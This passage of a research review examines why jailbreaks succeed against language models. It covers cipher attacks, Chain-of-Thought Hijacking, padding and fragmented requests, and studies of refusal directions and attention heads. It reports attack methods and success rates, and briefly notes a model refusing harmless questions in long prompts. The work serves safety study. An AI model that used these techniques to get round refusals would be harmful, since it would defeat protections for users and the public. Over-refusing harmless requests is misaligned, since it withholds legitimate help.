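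Unusual content may explain other losses. Llama 3.1 405B answered 95% of the original problems correctly but only 52% of the reworded unicorn versions. The test involved no extra work or jailbreak attempt. The model may have struggled with the unusual content, or the rewording may have spoiled some of the problems.

### Losses in newer models

In May 2026, Anthropic published a larger study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. The questions were harmless, so the study measured how the jailbreaks affected accuracy, not whether they overcame refusal. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

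| Question set | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios (planning gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

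Most of Opus's average loss comes from CloningScenarios, where it lost about a quarter of its accuracy. On the other four sets it lost at most 6%. Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking has an average loss of 11.4% by the same calculation, so the extra thinking accounts for only a small part of Opus's advantage over Haiku.

Two patterns in the results look like signs of overload. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to lower accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and accuracy tended to fall more on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where reasoning before the answer barely helped even without a jailbreak, and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where it raised accuracy by 25 points. The researchers suggest that complex jailbreaks may use capacity that multi-step reasoning needs, but they did not test this directly.

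Small errors that add up across reasoning steps could produce the second pattern without any shared limit. Suppose a jailbreak, for whatever reason, lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 95%. Accuracy then falls by 3 points on a question with one step and by 13 points, from 90% to 77%, on a question with five.

Many of the errors probably began with failures to decode the cipher. In the researchers' audit of GPQA Diamond answers from three models, the correlation between decoding success and precision on the task was 0.793. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Decoding failures can't explain every loss, though. The researchers cite an earlier finding that models reasoned worse when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately.

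They also ran a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, in which the model used tools and delegated work to copies of itself. The model was a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4.6, without the usual training to refuse. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on single questions, though ROT13, a simple cipher, lowered it by only 1.7%. These losses can't come from a conflict between answering and a trained tendency to refuse, so some jailbreaks do make the whole model worse. The test doesn't show whether the same strain stops other models from refusing.

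### Do more capable models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues concluded that the tax is no smaller for more capable models, because Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similarly large losses under most attacks. Anthropic's researchers concluded that it is smaller, and the two groups disagree partly because they count different things as losses.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so a question it can't decode usually counts against it. Nikolić and colleagues count only questions where the jailbreak gets an answer in the required format. An invented example shows the difference. Two models normally answer 80% of questions correctly. They still answer 80% of the questions they can read correctly, but give no usable answer to the rest.

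| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can read, out of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Correct answers | 48 | 76 |
| Loss if all questions count | 40% | 5% |
| Loss if only answered questions count | 0% | 0% |

Counting every question makes the stronger model look much less affected, although neither model has become worse at answering the questions it can read.

The choice of attacks matters too. Ciphers made up most of the Anthropic set, and more capable models decode them more accurately. Two of the attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested use another model to rewrite the prompt. If the rewritten prompt leaves out a number from a maths problem, no model can recover the answer, however capable it is.

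Anthropic's researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and question set. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode the text first, whereas Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered directly. Using only one way of asking would have underestimated the ability the models retained, usually by several percentage points. The larger Claude models probably gained more from having ten options because they could follow instructions to decode in stages. The studies tested different models, Llama models from 2024 and Claude models released in 2025 and 2026, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

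### More text or stranger text?

Anthropic's researchers made one attempt to separate the effect of the amount of added text from the effect of its strangeness. They measured strangeness by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. After they controlled for the number of added tokens, perplexity had no significant relation to the loss of accuracy. They conclude that the amount of text causes the burden, not its strangeness.

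However, perplexity may not measure familiarity well. Some of the longest jailbreaks replaced letters with repetitive symbols from rare scripts. These prompts had low perplexity because each symbol was fairly easy to predict from the ones before it, but they looked nothing like ordinary requests. The analysis also covers only accuracy on harmless questions, and unfamiliar text might affect refusal differently.

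Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, added harmless text around readable harmful requests. Long passages on a related subject raised the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 24% to 59%, while random text of the same length had much less effect. Moving the request within the text, without changing the length, also changed the success rate. They suspect that related text draws attention away from the request, and that safety training mostly contains requests followed immediately by a refusal. The first explanation would be a shortage of attention, and the second would be mismatched generalization.

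Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached a different conclusion about random text. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples, repeated examples or meaningless words, and found that length mattered more than content. With Llama models, meaningless text worked about as well as harmful examples or better. Repeating one example many times also worked well, although the repeats add little new information.

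Most of their prompts included an instruction meant to encourage harmful answers, which may explain part of the disagreement with Shah and colleagues. When the text consisted of examples, success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the longest length the models could handle. Neither a growing overload nor a growing distance from short training prompts would obviously produce that dip.

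Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured both refusal and ordinary ability. They gave models harmful and harmless tool-use tasks with clear, plain-language instructions and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, while its refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, but its refusal rate also fell, from about 80% to about 40% according to the paper's results section, or to about 10% according to its abstract.

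Both models got worse in general, but their refusal rates moved in opposite directions. This counts against the idea that safety is always the first ability to suffer when resources run short. Hadeliya and colleagues point out that some of GPT-4.1-nano's refusals may have had nothing to do with safety. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku declined to answer none of the harmless questions based on a false premise in prompts of 2,000 tokens, but about 90% of them at 128,000 tokens. Grok's lower refusal rate doesn't mean that long prompts made it more dangerous, because by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks.

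Hadeliya and colleagues also compared kinds of padding at the same length. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks best when the padding was fiction, somewhat less well with related encyclopedia articles, worse with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Random tokens are less familiar than task descriptions but hurt performance less, which suggests that familiarity isn't all that matters. But the scores reflect both refusal and ability, and the model did not have to carry out the other tasks. These studies come close to separating load from familiarity, but none varies the two independently, as the crossed design would.

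## Does longer reasoning protect refusal or weaken it?

Researchers can vary both how much computation a chain-of-thought model has and how much work the prompt demands. Longer reasoning should protect refusal if a load task works by using up scarce reasoning tokens, but weaken it if the scarce resource is attention.

### More reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first prediction in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025). They attacked two 2024 reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while asking them for different amounts of reasoning. They didn't train the models against the attacks.

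Many of their tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the success rate rose before it fell. The researchers believe this was because a model that reasoned very little couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction.

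The results for harmful requests were mixed. The researchers combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. Those scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when another model could rewrite each request up to 25 times and learn from its failures, they found little evidence that more reasoning helped. They attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the model's policies. The rewriting often removed the harmful intent and left a question the model was allowed to answer, while the judge still compared the answer with the original request.

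Prompts filled with examples of compliance succeeded up to 25% of the time when requests were rephrased in the past tense, compared with less than 5% for the original wording. More reasoning didn't seem to help. If a model has learned to treat questions about the past as acceptable, extra computation gives it no reason to refuse them.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them the level. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

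| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts to jailbreak. The design may exaggerate the trend in the success rates, because level 1 was tested only on prompts that had worked on higher levels, and level 5 only on prompts that had worked on lower ones.

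The researchers argue that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already knows to inputs unlike its training data. If so, these improvements could have come from better generalization, even if the models had not been short of computation.

### Where more reasoning doesn't help

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they ended its reasoning and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

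With the largest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 75% of the time, up from 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. In both tests the prompt told the model what to ignore or protect, and a longer chain of thought gave it more opportunity to apply that instruction.

Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning budget. This is weaker evidence against capacity exhaustion than it seems, because the requests came without a load task. If 100 tokens are enough to judge a plain request, 16,000 tokens can't add much. A better test would put the same load task before every request and vary the budget.

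When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer, robustness fell sharply as the reasoning got longer. With planted instructions, one model's score dropped from about 90% to below 20%. They explain that every additional token is another chance to write something forbidden. If that chance were one in 10,000 per token, the total chance would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The drop matters when attackers can read the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model becomes less likely to refuse in its answer.

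In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps more when the training data covers the components of the attacked input. They started from an OpenAI result in which images altered to fool a model succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 with vision, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

Researchers compared three related vision models that had received no training, some training or extensive training on altered images. An attacker adjusted an image to force a chosen reply, and the researchers tested whether telling the model to ignore text in the image made this harder. The instruction clearly helped the model with extensive training, made little difference to the one with some training, and made the one with none slightly easier to attack. In another experiment, a reasoning model gained little from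 longer reasoning until the researchers retrained the part that processes images.

The evidence comes mostly from images and doesn't measure refusal of harmful requests. But it shows how both explanations of jailbreaks could be partly right, because extra computation may help only with the kinds of input that training prepared the model to handle.

### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether longer reasoning weakens refusal. The attack puts a harmful request at the end of a long, harmless puzzle, so the model may reason about the puzzle for several minutes before it answers. Another model writes the prompt and revises it based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned.

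On 100 requests from HarmBench, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude Sonnet 4. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models reached 69% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% against o4-mini, 66% against Grok 3 Mini and 22% against Claude Sonnet 4. Four other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, answered every request.

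These rates depend on repeated revision, so they don't show how often a single prompt works. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also both a target and the judge. More importantly, the attack places the request after a lot of work and also blends it into the puzzle, which makes it harder to recognise. Mismatched generalization could therefore explain the high success rates too.

A smaller pilot varied the reasoning more directly, using s1-32B, an open reasoning model. Of 100 harmful requests, 27% succeeded when the researchers cut the reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% with reasoning of natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. This shows that reasoning can make a model more compliant, but the pilot had no puzzle, so it doesn't show that harmless reasoning dilutes a safety signal. A prompt that encourages thorough step-by-step work may also push the model towards answering,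 which would be a case of competing objectives.

In the other experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran the full attack on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests. It succeeded on 72% with minimal reasoning effort, 76% with low effort and 68% with high effort. The results differ by only two to four requests, which is too few to show that effort protected the model or weakened it. The researchers caution that the effort setting may not directly control the length of the reasoning.

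### Does the safety signal fade?

Zhao and colleagues propose that harmless reasoning takes attention away from the harmful request, which weakens the internal signal that leads to refusal. They call this explanation refusal dilution. To test it, they computed a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers. Removing the direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%, so the direction controls refusal in this model.

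They then measured the direction's strength after puzzle reasoning of six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, the direction weakened for harmful requests, mostly in the later layers, but changed little for harmless ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a smaller decline between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

The researchers used the same puzzle prompt throughout and made the shorter versions by cutting tokens from the middle of one long chain of thought, so the reasoning always began and ended the same way. The results for harmless requests make it less likely that every activation simply drifts with length, although the refusal signal for those requests was already low and could not fall much.

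But the experiment doesn't separate length from content, because the longer versions always contained more puzzle solving. It has no comparison with 47,000 tokens of filler or of reasoning about the request itself. The researchers also measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning and excluded the model's analysis of the request. The signal may be weak while the model works on a puzzle and recover once the model turns to the request.

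The attention measurements suggest that longer reasoning shifts the attention left for the prompt away from the harmful request and toward the puzzle. Zhao and colleagues divided the attention on the request by the attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt, leaving out attention on the reasoning tokens. This ratio fell by about 17%, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. If the reasoning had taken attention from everything in the prompt in equal proportion, as in the earlier example of dilution, the ratio would have stayed the same. For example, if the request received 1.9% of the attention and the puzzle text 10%, halving both would still give a ratio of 0.19.

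The researchers looked for attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer, whose attention ratio fell most as the reasoning got longer. Switching off six of these heads weakened the refusal direction more than switching off six random ones. Heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

This is good evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak works because those heads attend less to the request. Testing that would require making the same heads keep attending to the request during long reasoning and checking whether the model refuses again.

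### The Path Drift experiment

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025; not the group that developed bijection learning) report an even larger effect of load in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, though their experiment is harder to interpret. They gave two DeepSeek-R1 models harmful requests in either short prompts with a single goal or long prompts with several tasks and redundant context. The 14-billion-parameter model refused 21.54% of the time with short, low-load prompts and 4.04% with long, high-load ones. The 32-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 29.23% to 0.58%.

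Even under low load, the models failed to refuse most of the requests. The smaller model's percentages match 112 refusals out of 520 requests under low load and 21 under high load, so the increase in load can account for at most 91 of the 499 requests the model didn't refuse under high load.

The same 4.04% is also reported for two other changes, phrasing the task in the first person and adding a structured template, and for all three changes together. The high-load condition therefore seems to have been the complete attack, in which case the experiment compared it with versions that lacked one part.

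| Version of the attack | Refusal rate, 14B model | Refusal rate, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.04% | 0.58% |
| Low load | 21.54% | 29.23% |
| Third-person phrasing | 37.5% | 15.77% |
| No template | 42.69% | 16.73% |

On this reading, load mattered more for the larger model than for the smaller one. We might expect the reverse if load exhausts a limited capacity that grows with model size. Reducing the load also made the prompts shorter and simpler, so even the larger model's result doesn't show that the effort itself mattered.

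Huang and colleagues also found that first-person phrasing increased the models' average number of reasoning steps from 9 to 17 and delayed the first step about safety from the third to the ninth. Phrasing alone can therefore make a model reason for longer and consider safety later. In that case, the long reasoning may be partly a sign that the model has started on the task instead of considering whether to refuse.

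### Reasoning that supports refusal

Yang, Meier and colleagues found in *Beyond a Single Direction* (May 2026) that reasoning can also protect refusal. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B's activations away from refusal on 100 harmful requests it had previously refused. They varied whether the model kept its original reasoning, wrote new reasoning or had none.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Compliance |
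|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering changed 39% of refusals into compliance with the original reasoning in place and 70% without it, which suggests that the reasoning had helped the model refuse. The last row shows the opposite effect, where the model was no longer steered but was given the reasoning it had written under steering, and it complied with nearly half the requests. Reasoning therefore made the model more likely to give whichever response the reasoning supported.

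Yang and colleagues tested only one model, and they didn't run a test with no reasoning and no steering. Some of the 70% may therefore come from removing the reasoning alone. They also chose requests that the model refused when it did reason, so removing the reasoning could only reduce refusals. Removing it might have increased refusals on requests that the model had answered.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) offers a possible reason why reasoning tends to reinforce a decision. In four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, a probe on the activations at the first reasoning token could already predict whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt that the model later refused and one that it answered, the probe rated the refused prompt as the likelier refusal 84–95% of the time. The first token's text predicted refusal much less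 accurately.

They also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model write eight answers from each point. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of answers that were refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning. The text often appeared to switch between refusing and complying, but in about 74% of these cases at least 95% of the possible answers already had the same outcome.

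Turning reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both. Making the models reason beyond their natural stopping point didn't change the pattern. If a lack of computation had caused the errors, we would expect reasoning to make the models refuse more harmful requests and answer more harmless ones.

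Ri and colleagues didn't use long puzzles, so their findings may not apply to Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. Researchers could test this by applying the probe to hijacking prompts before the model starts to reason. If the probe already predicts compliance, the form of the prompt accounts for most of the weakening of refusal, before the long reasoning begins. If the probe predicts refusal but the model later complies, something during the reasoning has weakened the refusal.

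### Length without disguise

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of how it expresses the request. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 harmful requests. Some prompts stated the request in full. Others divided it into fragments that the model had to combine, and the last question was always neutral. The table shows the average share of safe responses.

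| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two complementary fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three linked fragments | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Models usually still refused a plainly stated request in a very long prompt, which counts against the idea that length alone dilutes the safety signal. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3 Flash, whose share of safe responses fell from 100% to 55%. Dividing the request had a much larger effect, lowering the average share of safe responses by 40 points or more even without added text.

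Adding text made the divided requests more successful, but nearly all of the change came in the first 16,000 tokens. If each token used up some of a limited resource, we might expect safety to keep falling between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Some models even became safer with added text. With four fragments, Qwen3-Next's share of safe responses rose from 29% without added text to 64% in the longest prompts.

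The models could accurately piece together harmless objectives split up in the same way, so difficulty finding the fragments doesn't explain most of the failures. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning effort improved refusal, especially in long prompts and with more complicated fragments. The reasoning texts suggested that the models had become better at recognising harmful intent. However, they still gave some unsafe responses and remained less likely to refuse a request they had to infer.

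This is a better case for needing computation than Wu and colleagues' plain requests, because the model must work out what the request is before judging it. But a longer prompt doesn't necessarily mean longer reasoning. The models in this study could largely ignore the added text, whereas a hijacked model has to work on the puzzle.

### Computation available and computation spent

The results conflict less if we distinguish the computation available to a model from the computation it uses to decide whether to refuse. For example, one model might write 1,000 reasoning tokens, 300 of them about whether to refuse, while another writes 10,000, with only 50 about that decision. The second model uses ten times as much computation overall but a sixth as much to decide whether to refuse.

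Zaremba and colleagues found that asking o1 models for more reasoning usually made attacks less successful. But at every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with a median amount of reasoning. The researchers call this "nerd sniping", because the model seems to get stuck in unproductive reasoning. Their automated attacker sometimes found this way of distracting the model. The correlation doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could produce both.

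The simplest version of capacity exhaustion, in which a load task uses up a fixed supply of computation, does not explain these findings well. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking works while the model produces far more reasoning than usual, and high reasoning effort did not protect GPT-5-mini. A narrower version is still possible, in which the model has enough computation but the prompt leads it to use too little on the safety question or to reach that question too late. The limit on how many layers can process a single token could also still matter for models that answer immediately.

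But the narrower version is partly a claim about training. If safety examples mostly consist of short requests, a model may learn to consider harm at the start of its reasoning but not to consider it again after a long puzzle. Mismatched generalization would then explain why the model uses its computation badly.

Researchers could extend the Qwen3-14B experiment to test how much of a real capacity limit remains. After puzzle reasoning of each length, they could add the same short passage returning to the request, then measure the refusal direction and record the model's answer. If refusal recovered equally after 1,000 and 47,000 tokens, this would suggest that the long reasoning had delayed the safety judgement without using up the capacity needed for it. If refusal recovered less after 47,000 tokens, and equally long filler did not have the same effect, this would suggest that the puzzle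 reasoning itself, rather than its length, had made the judgement harder.

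## What fails inside the model?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and turn that recognition into a refusal. A jailbreak could interfere with either step. It could also leave both steps intact and strengthen another tendency, such as following instructions, until it overrides the refusal. A jailbreak's success rate doesn't show which of these failures occurred, but researchers who can read and change the model's activations can look for each one.

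| Where refusal breaks | Mismatched generalization | Capacity exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the harm | It learned to recognise harm only in more familiar forms | Other work took up the computation that recognition needs |
| It recognises the harm, but this doesn't lead to refusal | It never learned to connect harm in this form with refusal | Recognition came too late, or too little computation remained to act on it |
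| Another tendency overrides the refusal | Doesn't apply, since this is competing objectives | Applies only if load had already weakened the refusal |

If a jailbroken model's activations show no sign that it detected the harm, that fits both explanations. If they show a clear sign, the model probably had enough computation to detect the harm, which counts against the most direct version of capacity exhaustion. But the detection may still have come too late. In the earlier 32-layer example, the model detected the harm at layer 26, two layers too late to refuse, and a probe on the last layer would have found the signal. The timing of the signal therefore matters too, and researchers have reported a delayed safety signal with degraded images.

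### Judging harm and refusing are separate

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports experiments on three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chat software usually adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that it has ended. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker. Removing the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates by about 15 and 17 points.

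At each position, the researchers computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests that the model handled wrongly. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful average. At the last marker, they were closer to the harmless average. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later.

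The researchers also changed the activations, because this pattern, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show that the model uses the information. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse nearly all harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions did different things.

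They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", whereas strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, weakening the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but weakening the refusal direction didn't.

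This is good evidence that a model can stop refusing without changing its judgement of harm. A weaker signal along the refusal direction, such as the weakening measured during long puzzle reasoning, therefore doesn't imply that the model has failed to recognise the harm.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the sign of harm hardly changed. So a model can recognize a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, even when the prompt adds no extra work.

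### Does the sign of harm survive a jailbreak?

The same researchers tested their harmfulness measure as a detector on prompts that had jailbroken each model. The table shows the share of those prompts it still classed as harmful.

| Jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffix found by optimisation | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Standard jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
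| Persuasive rewording | 42% | 65% | 75% |

Most of the suffix and template attacks succeeded even though the activations still marked the prompt as harmful. Persuasion more often removed this marking, at least in the Llama models. Persuasive rewordings, like past-tense requests, add no obvious load, so a model can fail to recognise harm without being overloaded.

The detector correctly classed 79–100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it was not simply classing everything as harmful. But those requests were plain questions, so the detector could still be reacting to the wording of jailbreak templates. Testing it on harmless requests placed in the same templates would be a stricter check. The detector also averages over all layers, so it can't show whether the sign of harm appeared early enough to affect the answer.

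Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested a wider range of attacks, with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open models. To find a harmfulness direction, they compared the harmful requests with harmless versions that ChatGPT wrote using mostly the same words. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt.

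Ball and colleagues measured the harmfulness signal at the marker that ends the user's message. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the activations there mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. A low value might therefore mean only that the model is about to comply, rather than that it failed to recognise harm. When Ball and colleagues used a direction averaged over all the tokens of the request, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

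The size of the drop also didn't predict how often an attack succeeded. An attack that casts the model as an evil confidant lowered the signal relatively little in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on 97% of requests. The largest drops came from two attacks that mix the harmful request with harmless writing tasks, and one of them succeeded on only 30% of requests to the same model.

The large drop for these two attacks could support capacity exhaustion, because they are the closest in the study to load tasks and overload should produce such a drop. However, both prompts end with a harmless task, so the activations at the end may reflect the recipe or poem that the model has just read about. Researchers could check this by putting all the harmless tasks before the harmful request and measuring the signal at the request's last word.

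Ball and colleagues took most of their attacks from Wei and colleagues but left out those that use Base64 or ROT13. Their results therefore don't cover the encoded requests that the two explanations were largely designed to account for.

### Two attention heads in Llama 2

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models to find the parts of a model that produce refusals. For each attention head, it calculated how strongly the head's output favoured a refusal word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement.

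The table shows how active the two heads were during some of the attacks. A value of 1 is the average activity on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (a suffix found by optimisation) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
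| DeepInception (fiction within fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CodeChameleon (an encrypted request inside code) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz (automatically varied templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen agreement components. But with GCG and PAIR, the refusal head of Llama 2 7B was as active as for a plain harmful request, and the agreement head was almost as active as for a harmless one. This looks more like an override than a failure to recognise harm. With DeepInception, the refusal head was almost inactive, so something must have gone wrong earlier in the model. With GPTFuzz, both heads were fairly inactive, which suggests that other parts of the model also matter.

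In Llama 2 7B, the researchers' probes classed DeepInception prompts as safe in every layer. By the final layers, though, they classed PAIR prompts as harmful, along with prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves its wording by trial and error. In one AutoDAN example, the model began with a refusal while its refusal head was strongly active. The head then became less active, and the model gave a useful answer. A complete failure to recognise harm can't explain why a model complies after it has started to refuse.

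He and colleagues also measured the correlation between how safe a jailbreak prompt scored on the probes and how far the heads' activity had shifted. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. They describe changes in representation as often resulting from the failure of specific components, but a correlation can't show which change came first.

Some of the correlation may also come from the method. The researchers measured the heads using the words that the probe's direction pointed to most strongly, so the two measures aren't independent. The heads in layers 21 and 26 are also more likely to pass on an earlier change than to cause it. The probes already classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, although they are less accurate there, and later heads can't change the activations of earlier layers at the same token.

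The method also measures only a head's direct effect on the next word, so an earlier head that detects harm and passes the information to later layers would score close to zero.

### Looking for harm in encoded requests

The probes classified CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer of Llama 2 7B, which may mean the model had not detected the harm. But these readings came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If the model decodes the request as it writes, signs of harm may appear only later.

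*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested a harmfulness probe on Llama 3.1 with requests in five ciphers that alter individual characters. The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (50% for guessing). After they fine-tuned the model to decode the ciphers, the unchanged probe did much better on all five, reaching 98.85%.

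A model that can read a cipher can therefore still recognize harm in the encoded text. If it answers anyway, it probably recognized the harm but failed to refuse, which fits mismatched generalization well. But the model had practiced the ciphers during fine-tuning, which may have reduced the computation needed to decode them, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that has to work out an unfamiliar code from examples in the prompt, as in bijection learning.

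It's hard to find a model for that experiment because researchers need access to the activations and many small open models can't read the codes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13 and that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. Two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave clearly harmful answers to about a fifth of 150 requests in Base64.

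Researchers can avoid the decoding problem by putting a readable request after a load task. They could make the task gradually harder while keeping its form the same, and measure the sign of harm at the end of the request and the sign of refusal at the last marker. If the sign of harm fades, that would support the most direct version of capacity exhaustion. If only the sign of refusal fades, the model still recognises the harm but fails to act on it.

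These measurements alone would not show what caused the jailbreak. The researchers would also have to restore the harm signal to its strength without a load task. If the model then refused, the loss of that signal had probably caused the failure. If it still complied, the main problem would lie later in the model's processing. The restored signal should be no stronger than normal, because a large enough boost can force a refusal that has little to do with how the jailbreak worked.

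### One mechanism or several?

Ball and colleagues also tested whether different jailbreaks change a model in the same way. For each type of attack, they recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of the prompt, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over many requests:

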